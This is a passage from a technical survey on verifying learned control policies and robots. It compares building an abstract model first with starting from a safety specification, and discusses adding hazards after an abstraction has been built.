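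Delgrange and colleagues report results for five standard control tasks with γ = 0.99. The last column below, which is not in their table, is their estimate of L_P multiplied by γ/(1 − γ) = 99. This product bounds the average error of any discounted reachability probability.

| Task | Abstract states | Estimated L_P | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 39.6 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 37.8 |
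| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64.3 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13.0 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53.4 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so these bounds certify nothing. Even the LunarLander estimate, the best of the five, is about 1,300 times too large to guarantee an average error of at most 0.01.

The estimator also counts real randomness as error, but this explains little of the high estimates here. In the standard versions of CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and Pendulum, the physics is deterministic once an episode has started. If a state and an action have only one possible successor, one minus the probability the model gives to that successor is exactly the one-step error. The high estimates must therefore come mostly from merging states that lead to different places, or from poorly learned transitions.

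As in the model with one-metre cells, merging can raise L_P without doing much harm, and there is some evidence that the same is true of these tasks. Delgrange and colleagues compared the total discounted reward in the real environment with the model's prediction. Their method scales each reward to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, so these totals can range from −50 to 50. The differences were fairly small, from 0.04 for LunarLander to 4.3 for Pendulum. But this comparison covers only the total reward from the start of an episode, so a model could do well on it and still be wrong about a rare collision.

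They then used the models to check one kind of safety property, whether the agent fails before the episode ends. The discounted failure probabilities ranged from 0 for MountainCar to 0.07 for LunarLander. Because of the discount, a low probability may mean that failures are rare or just that they happen late.

So the method produces a finite model that a computer can check, built without a particular property in mind. For now, further testing is needed to tell whether the model's answers are true of the real agent. The distilled policies performed about as well as the originals, and sometimes better, so it is reasonable to install them instead. However, Delgrange and colleagues report that policies very sensitive to noise, such as those in robotics simulations, are laborious to distil.

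### A latent model that gives one-sided guarantees

In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) also learn a compressed model from data, but they make it conservative. Their main example is a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A neural network steers it using 24 distance readings and the direction to the goal. The 24 readings and the robot's two position coordinates form a 26-dimensional state. A grid with only 10 intervals per dimension would have 10²⁶ cells.

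Reed and colleagues' encoder reduces the 26 numbers to 2. Many concrete states map to the same point in the plane, and they may move to different points in the next step. They therefore learn a set of possible next points for each point, using a statistical method called Gaussian process regression, which also provides a limit on its error. They divide the plane into cells and add a step from one cell to another whenever the set predicted from the first cell, enlarged by the error limit, touches the second. As with the traffic light, the model may have steps that the real system lacks, but it should include every step that the real system can take.

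If every run of the model from a cell reaches the goal safely, the real robot also reaches it safely from every state in that cell, with a confidence of at least 99.99%. This result applies to the original network in its environment, not to a distilled copy. In the robot example, the verified cells covered about 48% of the plane, and the rest was undecided or unsafe. One run of the real robot from an undecided cell near an obstacle was safe, and another from the same cell was unsafe.

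The reduction from 26 dimensions to 2 is relatively easy in this example because the room's obstacles are fixed. The robot's position determines all 24 distance readings, so two numbers are enough to describe the situation. Reed and colleagues chose the example partly for this reason, and their learned plane looks like a flipped and rescaled map of the room. Two numbers would not be enough in a room where people move.

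The guarantee also requires a deterministic system, a known limit on how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one state to a nearby one, and enough data for the regression to be accurate. The paper leaves random noise for future work.

The goal and the obstacles must be known before the method divides the plane into cells, because the cells follow their outlines. For a new obstacle, an engineer could keep the encoder and the learned dynamics and redo only the cells. But building the cells and the steps between them took about 104 minutes on average, compared with less than 10 minutes for all the training.

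### Recovering the environment from the agent's choices

An agent that can achieve many different goals presumably contains a lot of information about its environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this information can be extracted from agents that accept goals as input. A goal in their theorem is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the junction, then the dock", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

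The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses a series of either-or goals for the agent. Suppose an engineer wants to know how often the robot finds a person at the junction. The goal is to drive there 100 times, and either turn left first and meet people on at most k trips, or turn right first and meet people on more than k. A competent robot's first turn shows which outcome is more likely, so the robot doesn't have to make any of the trips. The engineer repeats the query with different values of k to find the value at which the robot switches from right to left, then divides that value by 100 to estimate the probability.

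The method gives much more useful estimates for common transitions than for rare ones. With δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error for a transition with probability 0.5 is at most 0.075. For a probability of 0.002, like the robot's chance of meeting someone, the limit is 0.0067, more than three times the probability itself. Lowering that limit to 0.0002 would take goals with about 111,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues note that an imperfect agent, or one that handles only goals of limited depth, need not have learned rare transitions at all. They also prove that nothing useful about the probabilities can be learned from an agent that is optimal only for goals it can achieve in the next step.

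The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that act at random, the theorem requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that chose its first turn by tossing a coin would succeed at least half as often as the best agent on these either-or goals, and its choice would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumes.

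This model describes the environment in full detail, so a large system still needs an abstraction before anyone can check it. Even the 24-state robot with three actions has 24 × 3 × 24 = 1,728 probabilities to estimate. Most trained policies also don't accept arbitrary goals. A network that has learned only to deliver parcels has no input for "turn left first and meet at most three people". To confirm that an agent is competent at all the necessary goals, somebody would also need to know the best possible chance of success for each one, which depends on the probabilities they are trying to find.

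Both theorems also assume that every state of the environment can be reached from every other. They therefore don't cover environments where an agent can do irreversible damage, such as one where a robot can fall down the stairs and be unable to climb back up, or one where a software agent can permanently delete a file.

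## Starting from the specification, and how the two orders compare

An engineer who already knows which property to check can avoid much of the work of extracting a full model from an agent. Only details that could change the result of that check matter, and a single violation is enough to show that the property fails. Many specification-first methods therefore start with a model that is far too coarse and add detail only where it is needed to check the property.

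### Adding detail after each false alarm

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues used spurious counterexamples to choose that detail. Their method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), works as follows:

1. Build a coarse abstraction and check the property on it.
2. If the property holds there, stop. A property about all runs then also holds of the concrete system.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample on the concrete system. If the replay succeeds, the violation is real.
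4. If the replay gets stuck, split the abstract state where that happened and check again.

Suppose a corridor has 11 cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a staircase at cell 10. The robot starts in cell 0 and moves one cell at a time. Its network drives it forward in cells 0 to 6 and backward in cells 7 and 8. In cell 9, a flaw makes the network drive it forward, down the stairs. The property is that the robot never reaches cell 10.

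The first abstraction has two states, "cells 0–9" and "cell 10". The network drives from cell 9 to cell 10, so the abstraction has a step from the first state to the second, and the model checker reports a path to the stairs. The replay fails because driving forward from cell 0 leads only to cell 1. The method then gives cell 9 its own state, because it is the only cell with a step to the stairs. The robot could enter cell 9 only by driving forward from cell 8, but the network drives backward there. The model checker now finds no path to the stairs, which proves that the robot is safe.

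Three abstract states were enough, and would still be enough for a corridor of 1,000 cells with the same behaviour near the stairs. But the model is useless for many other questions. For example, it cannot show whether the robot ever enters cell 8, because that cell shares a state with the starting cell.

### One network decision at a time

Predicate abstraction describes each abstract state by the truth values of a list of conditions, called predicates. The corridor model needs two predicates, "the cell number is at least 9" and "the cell number is at least 10". To check whether abstract state A has a step to abstract state B, a solver searches for a concrete state in A that has a step into B.

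*Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) added the network to this search. The solver must find a state in A where the step is possible and the network also chooses the action that causes it. This extra condition rules out the step from cell 8 to cell 9. Each search covers one decision, so it includes the network only once. Bounded model checking, a common alternative, encodes a whole run at once, so it needs a copy of the network for every step.

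Even with one copy, a general-purpose solver was too slow to be practical. Vinzent and colleagues got usable speeds from Marabou, a solver specialised in neural networks. Marabou treats whole-number variables as continuous, so when it returned a fraction such as 3.5 for one of them, they searched again with that variable at most 3, and then with it at least 4.

In that version, people had to supply the predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) used CEGAR to find them automatically. With a network involved, a replay can fail in a new way, by reaching a state where the required action is possible but the network chooses a different one, even though it chooses the required action elsewhere in the same abstract state. The tool then adds predicates that separate the two concrete states. If the replay is in cell 7 and the network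 chooses the required action in cell 5, the new predicate is "the cell number is above 5".

The evaluation covered 27 combinations of a task and a network, including stacking blocks, sliding-tile puzzles and a truck that has to cross a weak bridge. The networks had two hidden layers of at most 64 neurons. With a limit of 12 hours per combination, the tool proved 14 policies safe, found a path to an unsafe state in 6, and left 7 undecided. The slowest successful proof took almost the full 12 hours. The general model checker nuXmv found the same 6 violations, sometimes much faster, but proved no policy safe.

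The 14 proofs needed between 19 and 128 predicates. Although 128 predicates can distinguish up to 2¹²⁸ abstract states, the tool builds only those that the policy can reach from the given starting states. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, Vinzent and colleagues considered building the whole graph without a start condition and using it for any safety question. They rejected this property-agnostic alternative because restricting the graph to what the policy can reach was crucial to making the method practical.

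The drawback, as the 2023 paper acknowledges, is that a new start condition requires a new run. In the corridor, a tool that explores only from cell 0 never examines what the network does in cell 9. The engineer gets a correct proof but doesn't learn about the flaw in cell 9, which matters if somebody later starts the robot there.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to probabilities. The extended method can decide whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below a given limit, and running it repeatedly with different limits gives upper and lower bounds on that probability.

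### Merging states for one formula

A verifier can also start from the full system and merge all states whose differences don't matter to one formula. *Formula-Dependent Equivalence for Compositional CTL Model Checking* (Aziz, Shiple and colleagues, 1994) defines an equivalence between such states for systems made of several interacting machines, with the aim of shrinking each machine before combining them. CTL is the part of CTL\* in which every time symbol comes directly after ∀ or ∃.

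In their example, a machine has two possible sequences of outputs:

- request, idle, acknowledgement, end of transmission
- request, idle, acknowledgement, idle

The property is that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. Bisimulation keeps the two request states separate because their sequences end differently. But no request can follow either ending, so the property must hold from there on and the difference is irrelevant. Merging states whose differences don't affect the property reduces the machine from eight states to five.

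The general method first looks for states in which, whatever the other machines do, the formula is certain to be true or certain to be false. It can merge states within each group if they also agree on every smaller formula inside the main one, so a longer formula usually allows fewer merges. Finding every such state would take exponential time in the worst case, so Aziz and colleagues used a faster calculation that misses some. They had not yet implemented the method.

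Katoen, Kemna and colleagues (2007) used a similar idea for Markov chains in *Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking*. They changed one condition of probabilistic bisimulation so that related states must agree on an adjustable set F of formulas instead of on all the labels. If F contains only the formulas needed to compute the chance of a close encounter, all the close states merge into one state, and all the states from which a close encounter is impossible merge into another.

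The resulting quotient preserves every formula built from F with "and", "not" and bounds on the probability of reaching one condition while another holds. An engineer can therefore choose F to cover a single question, a family of questions, or everything the labels can express.

### The state of specification-first checking in 2026

Most current tools for learned policies take a property as input. Marzari and colleagues' July 2026 survey describes a process in which a solver receives a trained policy and a safety property, and returns a counterexample, a guarantee or a map of the unsafe inputs. Only three methods in the survey's comparison table deal with more than one decision at a time. Standard benchmarks exist for single decisions but not for whole runs.

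A given property can also add work. To check a temporal logic formula on a whole run, a tool usually translates it into an automaton that tracks how much of the formula the run has satisfied so far. The tool then explores every combination of a system state and an automaton state. Marzari and colleagues warn that the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original system.

Maps of unsafe inputs are a newer kind of result. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the inputs that lead to an unsafe output. A sampling method took 0.3 seconds to find about 90% of them, with an error of 0.06%. Such a map can be useful for more than the property it was made for. For example, a map of every input on which the robot drives forward helps with any later question about when it does so. But the map describes only the policy, so it can't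 show which of those inputs the robot will encounter.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Probably the best-known safety programme that requires an explicit specification is much more ambitious. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that advanced AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees, which need three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the outside world
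- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, in a form that others can check

For the delivery robot, these could be a Markov decision process, the formula P≤0.01(◇close) and a model checker. For an AI system that runs a power grid or designs medicines, somebody would have to define unacceptable harm mathematically, which is much harder than labelling the states where a robot is close to a person.

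Guaranteed Safe AI needs a specification before it can prove anything, but its world model need not be built for one property. A model of a power grid could be used to check for blackouts this year and transformer damage next year, provided that it includes transformer temperature. The proposal is therefore compatible with either order. If its designers want a reusable world model, they must decide what to include before knowing which properties they will check, as must anyone who builds a property-agnostic abstraction.

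The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded a programme on this plan, Safeguarded AI, which has supported work on practical applications and on languages for writing world models and specifications.

### Extracting an automaton before or during the check

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) compared the two orders directly. Both of its model-based methods used L\*, which learns an automaton by querying the network. One extracted an automaton that approximated the whole network and then checked the property on it.

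The second method, property-directed verification, checks each automaton against the property as soon as L\* proposes it. If the automaton accepts a forbidden sequence, the tool runs the network on that sequence. If the network accepts it too, the violation is real and the search ends. If not, L\* uses the sequence to correct the automaton. When the automaton accepts no forbidden sequences, the tool tests random sequences to see whether the network accepts any that the automaton rejects. If it finds none, it reports that the property holds, with a small statistical margin of error.

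The automaton may accept sequences that the network rejects, as long as the specification forbids none of them, so it can be much smaller than an exact copy of the network.

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 networks to imitate random automata and ran 138 checks, each with a 10-minute limit. They also included plain random testing.

| Method | Average time | Violations found | Average length of counterexample | Average queries to the network |
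|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract an automaton first | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |
| Random testing | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |

Extracting first produced automata with 319 states on average, compared with 26 for the property-directed method. But an extracted automaton can be reused, and the average times count its full extraction time against a single property. If checking a new property on it takes almost no time, the two methods take the same total time after 444/21 ≈ 21 properties. The experiment had fewer than five properties per network.

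The property-directed method found at least 79 violations that extraction missed. Reusing the extracted automaton doesn't recover them, because it repeats the same errors each time. The time limit may explain some of the misses. Others probably occurred because extraction tests the automaton on random sequences, which rarely include the few that matter for a given property.

The comparison may also be biased toward the property-directed method, because Khmelnitsky and colleagues both designed that method and ran the comparison. For extraction, they used a version of L\* with random tests rather than the method of Weiss and colleagues, which uses the network's internal states. However, the 10-minute limit makes extraction look faster than it is, since some runs would have taken longer to finish.

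They repeated the comparison on seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, as a contact-tracing system might. All three methods found a violation in every network. Extraction took 656 seconds on average and the property-directed method took 0.4 seconds, with automata of only two states. At those speeds, extracting an automaton once and reusing it would save time only after about 1,600 properties.

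In the main experiment, random testing found the most violations without building a model. Its counterexamples were long and hard to interpret, whereas the property-directed method's automata often revealed a pattern. In one case, the network wrongly accepted the sequence a, b, c, e, e, and the automaton had a loop for the first four letters. The network made the same mistake when those four letters were repeated from 1 to 100 times.

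Random tests are also easy to reuse, because the network's output on a sequence doesn't depend on the property. An engineer can store the outputs and check them against each new property.

### Minimising a system before checking it

An exact quotient misses no violations, so the only question is whether it saves time. Fisler and Vardi studied this for systems without probabilities in papers published between 1998 and 2002. According to Katoen and colleagues' summary of the results, minimisation made the systems drastically smaller, but minimising a system and then checking it took significantly longer than checking the original.

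This is least surprising for invariants, the properties that hold when the system never reaches a bad state. A model checker can start from the bad states and work backwards, adding every state that leads to them until it finds no more. Partition refinement, the algorithm that computes the quotient, does similar backward calculations for every block of states, including blocks irrelevant to the invariant.

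Checking a Markov chain is slower because it involves solving equations or multiplying large matrices, so minimising the chain first can save more time. Katoen and colleagues found that minimisation often reduced the total time, especially when they tailored it to the property being checked.

| System | Original states | General quotient | Quotient for one property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polling server, 15 stations | 737,280 | 737,280 | 45 |
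| Mutual exclusion, 5 processes | 308,800 | 18,501 | 2,159 |
| Mutual exclusion, 6 processes | 3,377,344 | Not finished | 5,166 |
| Workstation cluster, 2 × 256 machines | 2,373,652 | 1,187,597 | 226,787 |
| File sharing, 4 downloaders | 1,048,576 | 792 | Not reported |

The property for the polling server is that station 1 is served before any other. Checking this only requires distinguishing station 1 from the rest, whereas the general quotient presumably has to keep all 15 stations apart because each has its own label. The tailored quotient cut the total time from 32 seconds to 0.6. The quotient that reduced a wireless protocol from 1,125 states to 71 was also tailored to one property, the loss of too many messages, so it doesn't preserve every PCTL\* formula.

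The mutual exclusion algorithm, in which processes toss coins to decide which one may use a shared resource, shows when reusing a general quotient saves time. With five processes, checking the original takes 0.84 seconds. The general quotient takes 2.88 seconds to compute and 0.12 seconds to check, while a tailored quotient takes 0.51 seconds in total. If later properties take about as long as the first, the general quotient takes less total time than checking the original from the fifth property onward, and less than making a tailored quotient for each property from the eighth onward.

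For file sharing, the general quotient saved time on the first property. Computing the quotient and checking it took 10.2 seconds, of which the check took 0.005 seconds, while checking the original took 22 seconds. But a smaller model isn't always faster to check. For a question about the workstation cluster's long-run service quality, the general quotient had half as many states as the original but took 175 seconds to check instead of 103, because the equations converged more slowly.

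All these systems were hand-written models. A learned agent rarely has the exact symmetries that make such large reductions possible.

### The price of not knowing the objective

Data can be harder to get than computing time. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that explores an unknown environment before anyone gives it a reward function. The data it collects must be good enough to find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function given later.

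Their algorithm needs a number of episodes proportional to S²A/ε², where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and ε is the permitted error, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on episode length. If the reward is known from the start, SA/ε² is enough. They also proved that no algorithm can avoid the S² in the worst case, so not knowing the reward in advance multiplies the number of episodes needed by roughly S.

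To see where this factor comes from, consider one action in one state. For a single known objective, the agent needs to estimate one number, the average value of the next state. To be ready for any objective, it needs an accurate probability for every set of next states, and S states form 2ˢ sets. A standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives the number of samples that is enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, when values lie between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 possible next states:

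| What the samples must answer | Samples |
|---|---|
| One question, known in advance | 18,400 |
| 1,000 questions, all known in advance | 53,000 |
| Any question about the next state | 3.5 million |

Compared with preparing for one question, preparing for a thousand listed questions takes less than three times as many samples, while preparing for every possible question takes about 190 times as many. An engineer who can't predict the exact hazard may therefore save many samples by writing a long list of candidates.

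The theorem is about finding good policies, so it doesn't directly apply to checking a fixed one. It also describes the worst case, and environments where each action has only a few possible outcomes are easier. But the number of states, S, is enormous for an agent with a camera, so exploring without an objective is realistic only after somebody has reduced it.

### When each order wins

Starting from the specification is clearly better when there are only a few properties to check and they are already known. It is usually faster than extracting a model first, and in the experiments on recurrent networks it also found more violations. It suits agents that developers retrain often.

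Building the model first can work better than starting from the specification when the model is exact and small, or when there are many questions about an agent that doesn't change. A model built earlier may also be the only thing left to check when a new property comes up, an advantage that none of these experiments measured. Every specification-first method has to go back to the original agent for each new property, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn the network or if the data came from a building that has since been renovated.

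The experimenters in these comparisons knew all their properties from the start, so they did not test whether a finished model can express a hazard discovered later, which is the concern that motivates building the model first. Their results do bear on one premise of the case for building first, that a fresh check for each property takes too much work.

The simplest way to combine the two orders is to keep the original system alongside the general model. The engineer can answer most questions from the 12-state model of the delivery robot, and return to the 24-state system to add the camera when somebody asks about recording. This is CEGAR starting from the general model, which is a better starting point than a blank one.

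Work done for one property can also help with the next. Vinzent and colleagues save time between refinements by remembering which steps are impossible. If no cell from 0 to 8 leads to cell 9, for example, no smaller group of those cells does either. They reuse such facts within a single check, but because the facts describe only the policy and its environment, a tool could also keep them for later properties.

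In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) build a general, interpretable abstraction of the policy, check it, and then search for failures before deployment. They add the search because model checking is only as good as the abstraction and the recorded runs used to build it. The search can find failures that are missing from the recordings, but it still needs a definition of failure.

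## Expressing a hazard after the abstraction has been built

Suppose the delivery robot has worked for a year when somebody objects that it films people as it passes them. Nobody had listed this as a hazard, and the engineer has only the 12-state model. Whether that model can express the hazard depends on which concrete states are hazardous and which concrete states the abstraction merged.

### The union test

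Write H for the set of hazardous concrete states and h for the map from concrete to abstract states. The model can express the hazard exactly when H is a union of abstract states, so that H never contains only part of a merged group:

if h(s) = h(t), then s and t are both in H or both outside it.

If no abstract state contains both hazardous and harmless concrete states, the engineer adds a label that is true in the abstract states that make up H, the set of hazardous concrete states. Otherwise, either truth value for the label is wrong for some concrete state in each mixed abstract state.

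"Carrying a load near a person" covers 3 positions × 2 camera settings = 6 of the 24 concrete states. These form three complete pairs, so a new label on three abstract states captures the hazard exactly. "Recording near a person" also covers six concrete states, one for each combination of position and load, but each belongs to a different pair. The other state in each pair has the camera off, so the test fails for all six pairs.

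Adding a label that passes the test preserves all the model's existing guarantees. The step-matching conditions of simulation and bisimulation do not involve labels, so they still hold after the engineer adds one on which merged states agree. The bound on discounted reachability also applies to the new label without new measurements.

Of the 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 subsets of the 24 concrete states, only 2¹² = 4,096 are unions of abstract states and therefore pass. But hazards are described with facts such as "load" and "person nearby" rather than chosen at random, and any hazard described entirely by facts kept in the model will pass.

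### Possibly and certainly hazardous states

An engineer who has only the abstraction can still get bounds by using two labels in place of the missing one. An abstract state is possibly hazardous if at least one of its concrete states is in H, and certainly hazardous if all of them are. (The possible and definite steps in the stop-button example apply the same idea to transitions.) For "recording near a person", six of the robot's abstract states are possibly hazardous and none are certainly hazardous.

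Every run that enters a certainly hazardous state enters H, and every run that enters H enters a possibly hazardous state. If the model's probabilities are exact, then

P(◇certainly hazardous) ≤ P(◇H) ≤ P(◇possibly hazardous)

Suppose the robot meets people only at the junction, with the same invented chance of 0.002 per trip as before. Over five trips, the probability that it records somebody is between 0 and 0.00996. If the permitted limit is 0.01, the upper bound shows that the robot stays within it, whatever the camera does. With a sixth trip, the upper bound rises to 0.0119 and the check is inconclusive. The lower bound stays at zero, so the check can never prove a violation.

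The 12-state model cannot narrow this range. The true probability is 0.00996 if the camera is always on and 0 if it is always off, but the model is the same in both cases. If the engineer knows from another source that the camera is on three quarters of the time, regardless of whether people are around, the chance of a recorded encounter is about 0.0015 per trip, or 0.0075 over five trips.

The engineer needs the "possibly hazardous" label to show that the robot avoids a hazard, and the "certainly hazardous" label to show that an alarm sounds only during a real hazard. Reed and colleagues, who compress a system's state to two dimensions before verifying it, similarly enlarge the unsafe regions and shrink the goal region.

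In one example, a six-dimensional system without obstacles, the whole compressed space satisfied the property. Adding an obstacle reduced this to about 47%. Part of the drop reflects real danger, but part comes from merging, because some runs that miss the obstacle in the original space cross it in the compressed one.

### Splitting the mixed states

Splitting each of the six mixed states by camera setting gives a model with 18 states, in which the hazard passes the union test. These states are enough to predict the hazard if the camera's setting at each step is random and independent of its previous setting, but may not be enough otherwise.

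In the earlier example, however, a camera that is on stays on with probability 0.9, and one that is off comes on with probability 0.3. A loaded robot in the corridor with nobody nearby then has a 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.0018 chance of recording somebody in the next step if its camera is on, and a 0.0006 chance if it is off. These two states are no longer bisimilar, so partition refinement separates them too. If the robot keeps making trips, the splitting continues until the model has all 24 original states again. A single label added late can therefore make the model much larger than one would expect from the number of mixed states.

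The engineer cannot split a state using the abstraction alone, even with a log of the abstract states visited. Splitting requires the original model if it was handwritten, or either the raw recordings or the encoder if it was learned. With the recordings, the engineer can mark whether the new hazard is present at each moment, split the states and estimate the transitions again. With only the encoder, the engineer has to run the agent again and map each new observation to an abstract state.

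Even with full recordings, there may be little data about the new states. In the earlier example, the robot met a person on 11 of 5,000 trips. Perhaps the camera was on for 8 of these encounters and off for 3. The refined model has the right states, but the engineer has only three cases from which to estimate what happens after an encounter with the camera off.

### Hazards that depend on history, on several runs or on reasons

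Some hazards can't be expressed as sets of states because they depend on what happened earlier. Suppose people complain that the robot lingers, meaning that it spends two or more steps close to a person between deliveries. When the robot is at the junction with a person nearby, its state is the same whether this is its first such step or its fifth.

The remedy is a memory automaton, a small machine that reads the labels during a run and keeps track of what matters. Here it needs three memory states:

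- 0: no close step since the last delivery
- 1: one close step
- 2: two or more close steps

Each step labelled "close" raises the memory by one, up to 2, and "delivered" resets it to 0. The combined model has at most 12 × 3 = 36 states. Lingering is now the set of states with memory 2, so it passes the union test. The labels determine the memory exactly, so it adds no one-step error. But the memory can only track events the model can express, and the 12-state model still cannot count recorded encounters.

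Checking secrecy requires comparing several runs, as with the robot whose turns revealed its load. If the requirement applies to every pair of runs, a verifier can check it on two copies of the 12-state model side by side, which together have 12 × 12 = 144 states. A requirement that some matching run exists is harder to check.

A hazard may also concern the reasons for an action. For example, people might suspect that the robot slows down near staff only because staff can report it. If the model includes whether the person nearby is a member of staff, the engineer can compare what the robot does near staff with what it does near other people. But two networks that choose the same actions in every situation produce the same model even if their internal computations differ, so telling them apart requires a model of those computations.

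### Labels chosen before training

Delgrange and colleagues reserve some bits of every abstract state in their learned Markov models for a fixed list of labels. Their claim that a user can check any property therefore applies only to properties built from those labels.

The only late hazards that are sure to pass the union test are combinations of the listed labels. For the delivery robot, "delivered" and "close" are never true together, so every state is delivered, close or neither. These three groups can be combined into 2³ = 8 sets of states, including the empty set and the set of all states. "Carrying a load near a person" isn't one of them. It passes in the 12-state model because the engineer kept load and person as separate facts. A trained encoder might keep them in its other bits too, but copying the two labels doesn't guarantee it.

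A late label that almost passes can still be useful. Let m be the share of visited concrete states whose true label differs from the one given to their abstract state. Each of these contributes an error of at most 1, so the earlier argument for discounted reachability becomes e ≤ m + γ(e + L_P), which gives

e ≤ (m + γ L_P) / (1 − γ)

Suppose people are nearby in 0.2% of steps, the camera is off in a quarter of those, and the engineer marks all six mixed states as hazardous. Then m = 0.0005, which adds 0.05 to the bound when γ = 0.99. To measure m, the engineer needs the encoder and some concrete states with the new label.

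### Setting a constraint after learning a world model

Robotics researchers have tried adding constraints to world models that a robot has already learned. They use safety filters, which check each action a controller proposes and replace it if it is likely to lead to failure. In these world models, an encoder turns camera images into a latent state, usually a long list of numbers, and a dynamics model predicts the next one.

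The method of Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, uses images that people have labelled as safe or failed. From these it trains a classifier ℓ, which is negative for latent states that show a failure. The filter also has to recognise states from which failure is unavoidable, so it computes

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)]}

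where z′ is the next latent state after action a. V is negative if the failure has already happened or if even the best action is expected to end in one. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when two blocks had fallen over. V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle. It kept the car safe from 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a filter that was given the car's exact position. They then used a real robot arm to lift an open bag of Skittles, and trained the spill classifier after they had finished the world model. A deliberately poor controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, only one sweet fell out.

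The hazard was labelled late, but it had been anticipated when the training data was collected. Of the 1,300 recordings used to train the world model, 150 showed people spilling sweets on purpose. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe behaviour. The filter failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags. The researchers attribute this to the dynamics model, which had not learned how the new bags move, even though the encoder recognised them as similar.

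The latent state in this experiment has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers, whereas the finite model of CartPole has 9 bits. The larger state can hold many more details that nobody asked about during training, but it is far too large for a model checker to enumerate. Nakamura and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and each new constraint requires computing V again.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids that recomputation. The user supplies an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter treats any latent state similar enough to the image's as a failure. Training uses randomly chosen recorded images as constraints, so one value function covers many constraints. On a real robot arm that swept objects across a table, the filter recognised a forbidden region halfway between two others, which none of three filters trained for fixed regions did.

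The filter had to learn which kind of similarity matters, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network, the projector, on pairs of images labelled by how close together the cars in them were. In their simulated car task, the filter judged 48.0% of unsafe states safe without the projector and 8.2% with it. (These are the reported false-positive rates, and the reported precision implies that a "positive" is a verdict of safe.) Training therefore fixed the kind of hazard, being near a certain position, and the user chose only the position afterwards.

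The projector kept the car's position but lost its heading, which determines whether the car can still turn away in time. When Agrawal and colleagues used only the projector's output for both the current state and the constraint, the car stayed safe from 50.4% of starting states, compared with 92.4% when they used the full latent states. They limit their claims to constraint images that the world model saw during training.

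Constraints can also be given in words, such as "avoid the milk box". Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter for many such instructions. In one set of tests, the controller was set to steer a robot arm towards the named object. With the filter on, the arm still hit the object in 26% of runs when the object had appeared in training and in 52% when it had not. The filter handles only the types of constraint it was trained on, such as avoiding or approaching an object.

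They also tested a constraint that depends on history, which was to stack coloured blocks in a given order. At each stage, the filter receives an instruction that names only the next block, so something outside the filter must track the stage, as a memory automaton would. Using camera images, the arm grasped the blocks in the right order in 80% of runs with three blocks and 64% with four.

### Hazards that the sensors miss

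A late constraint can also fail because the sensors never recorded the relevant fact. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With only a colour camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. When the world model also received infrared images, the filter succeeded in every trial.

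Kim and colleagues measure the problem by how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. The score is 1 if the observation determines the label and 0 if it gives no information about it, so it is a graded version of the union test. Colour images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. A classifier using only colour images was still right 87% of the time, so accuracy would have greatly understated the problem.

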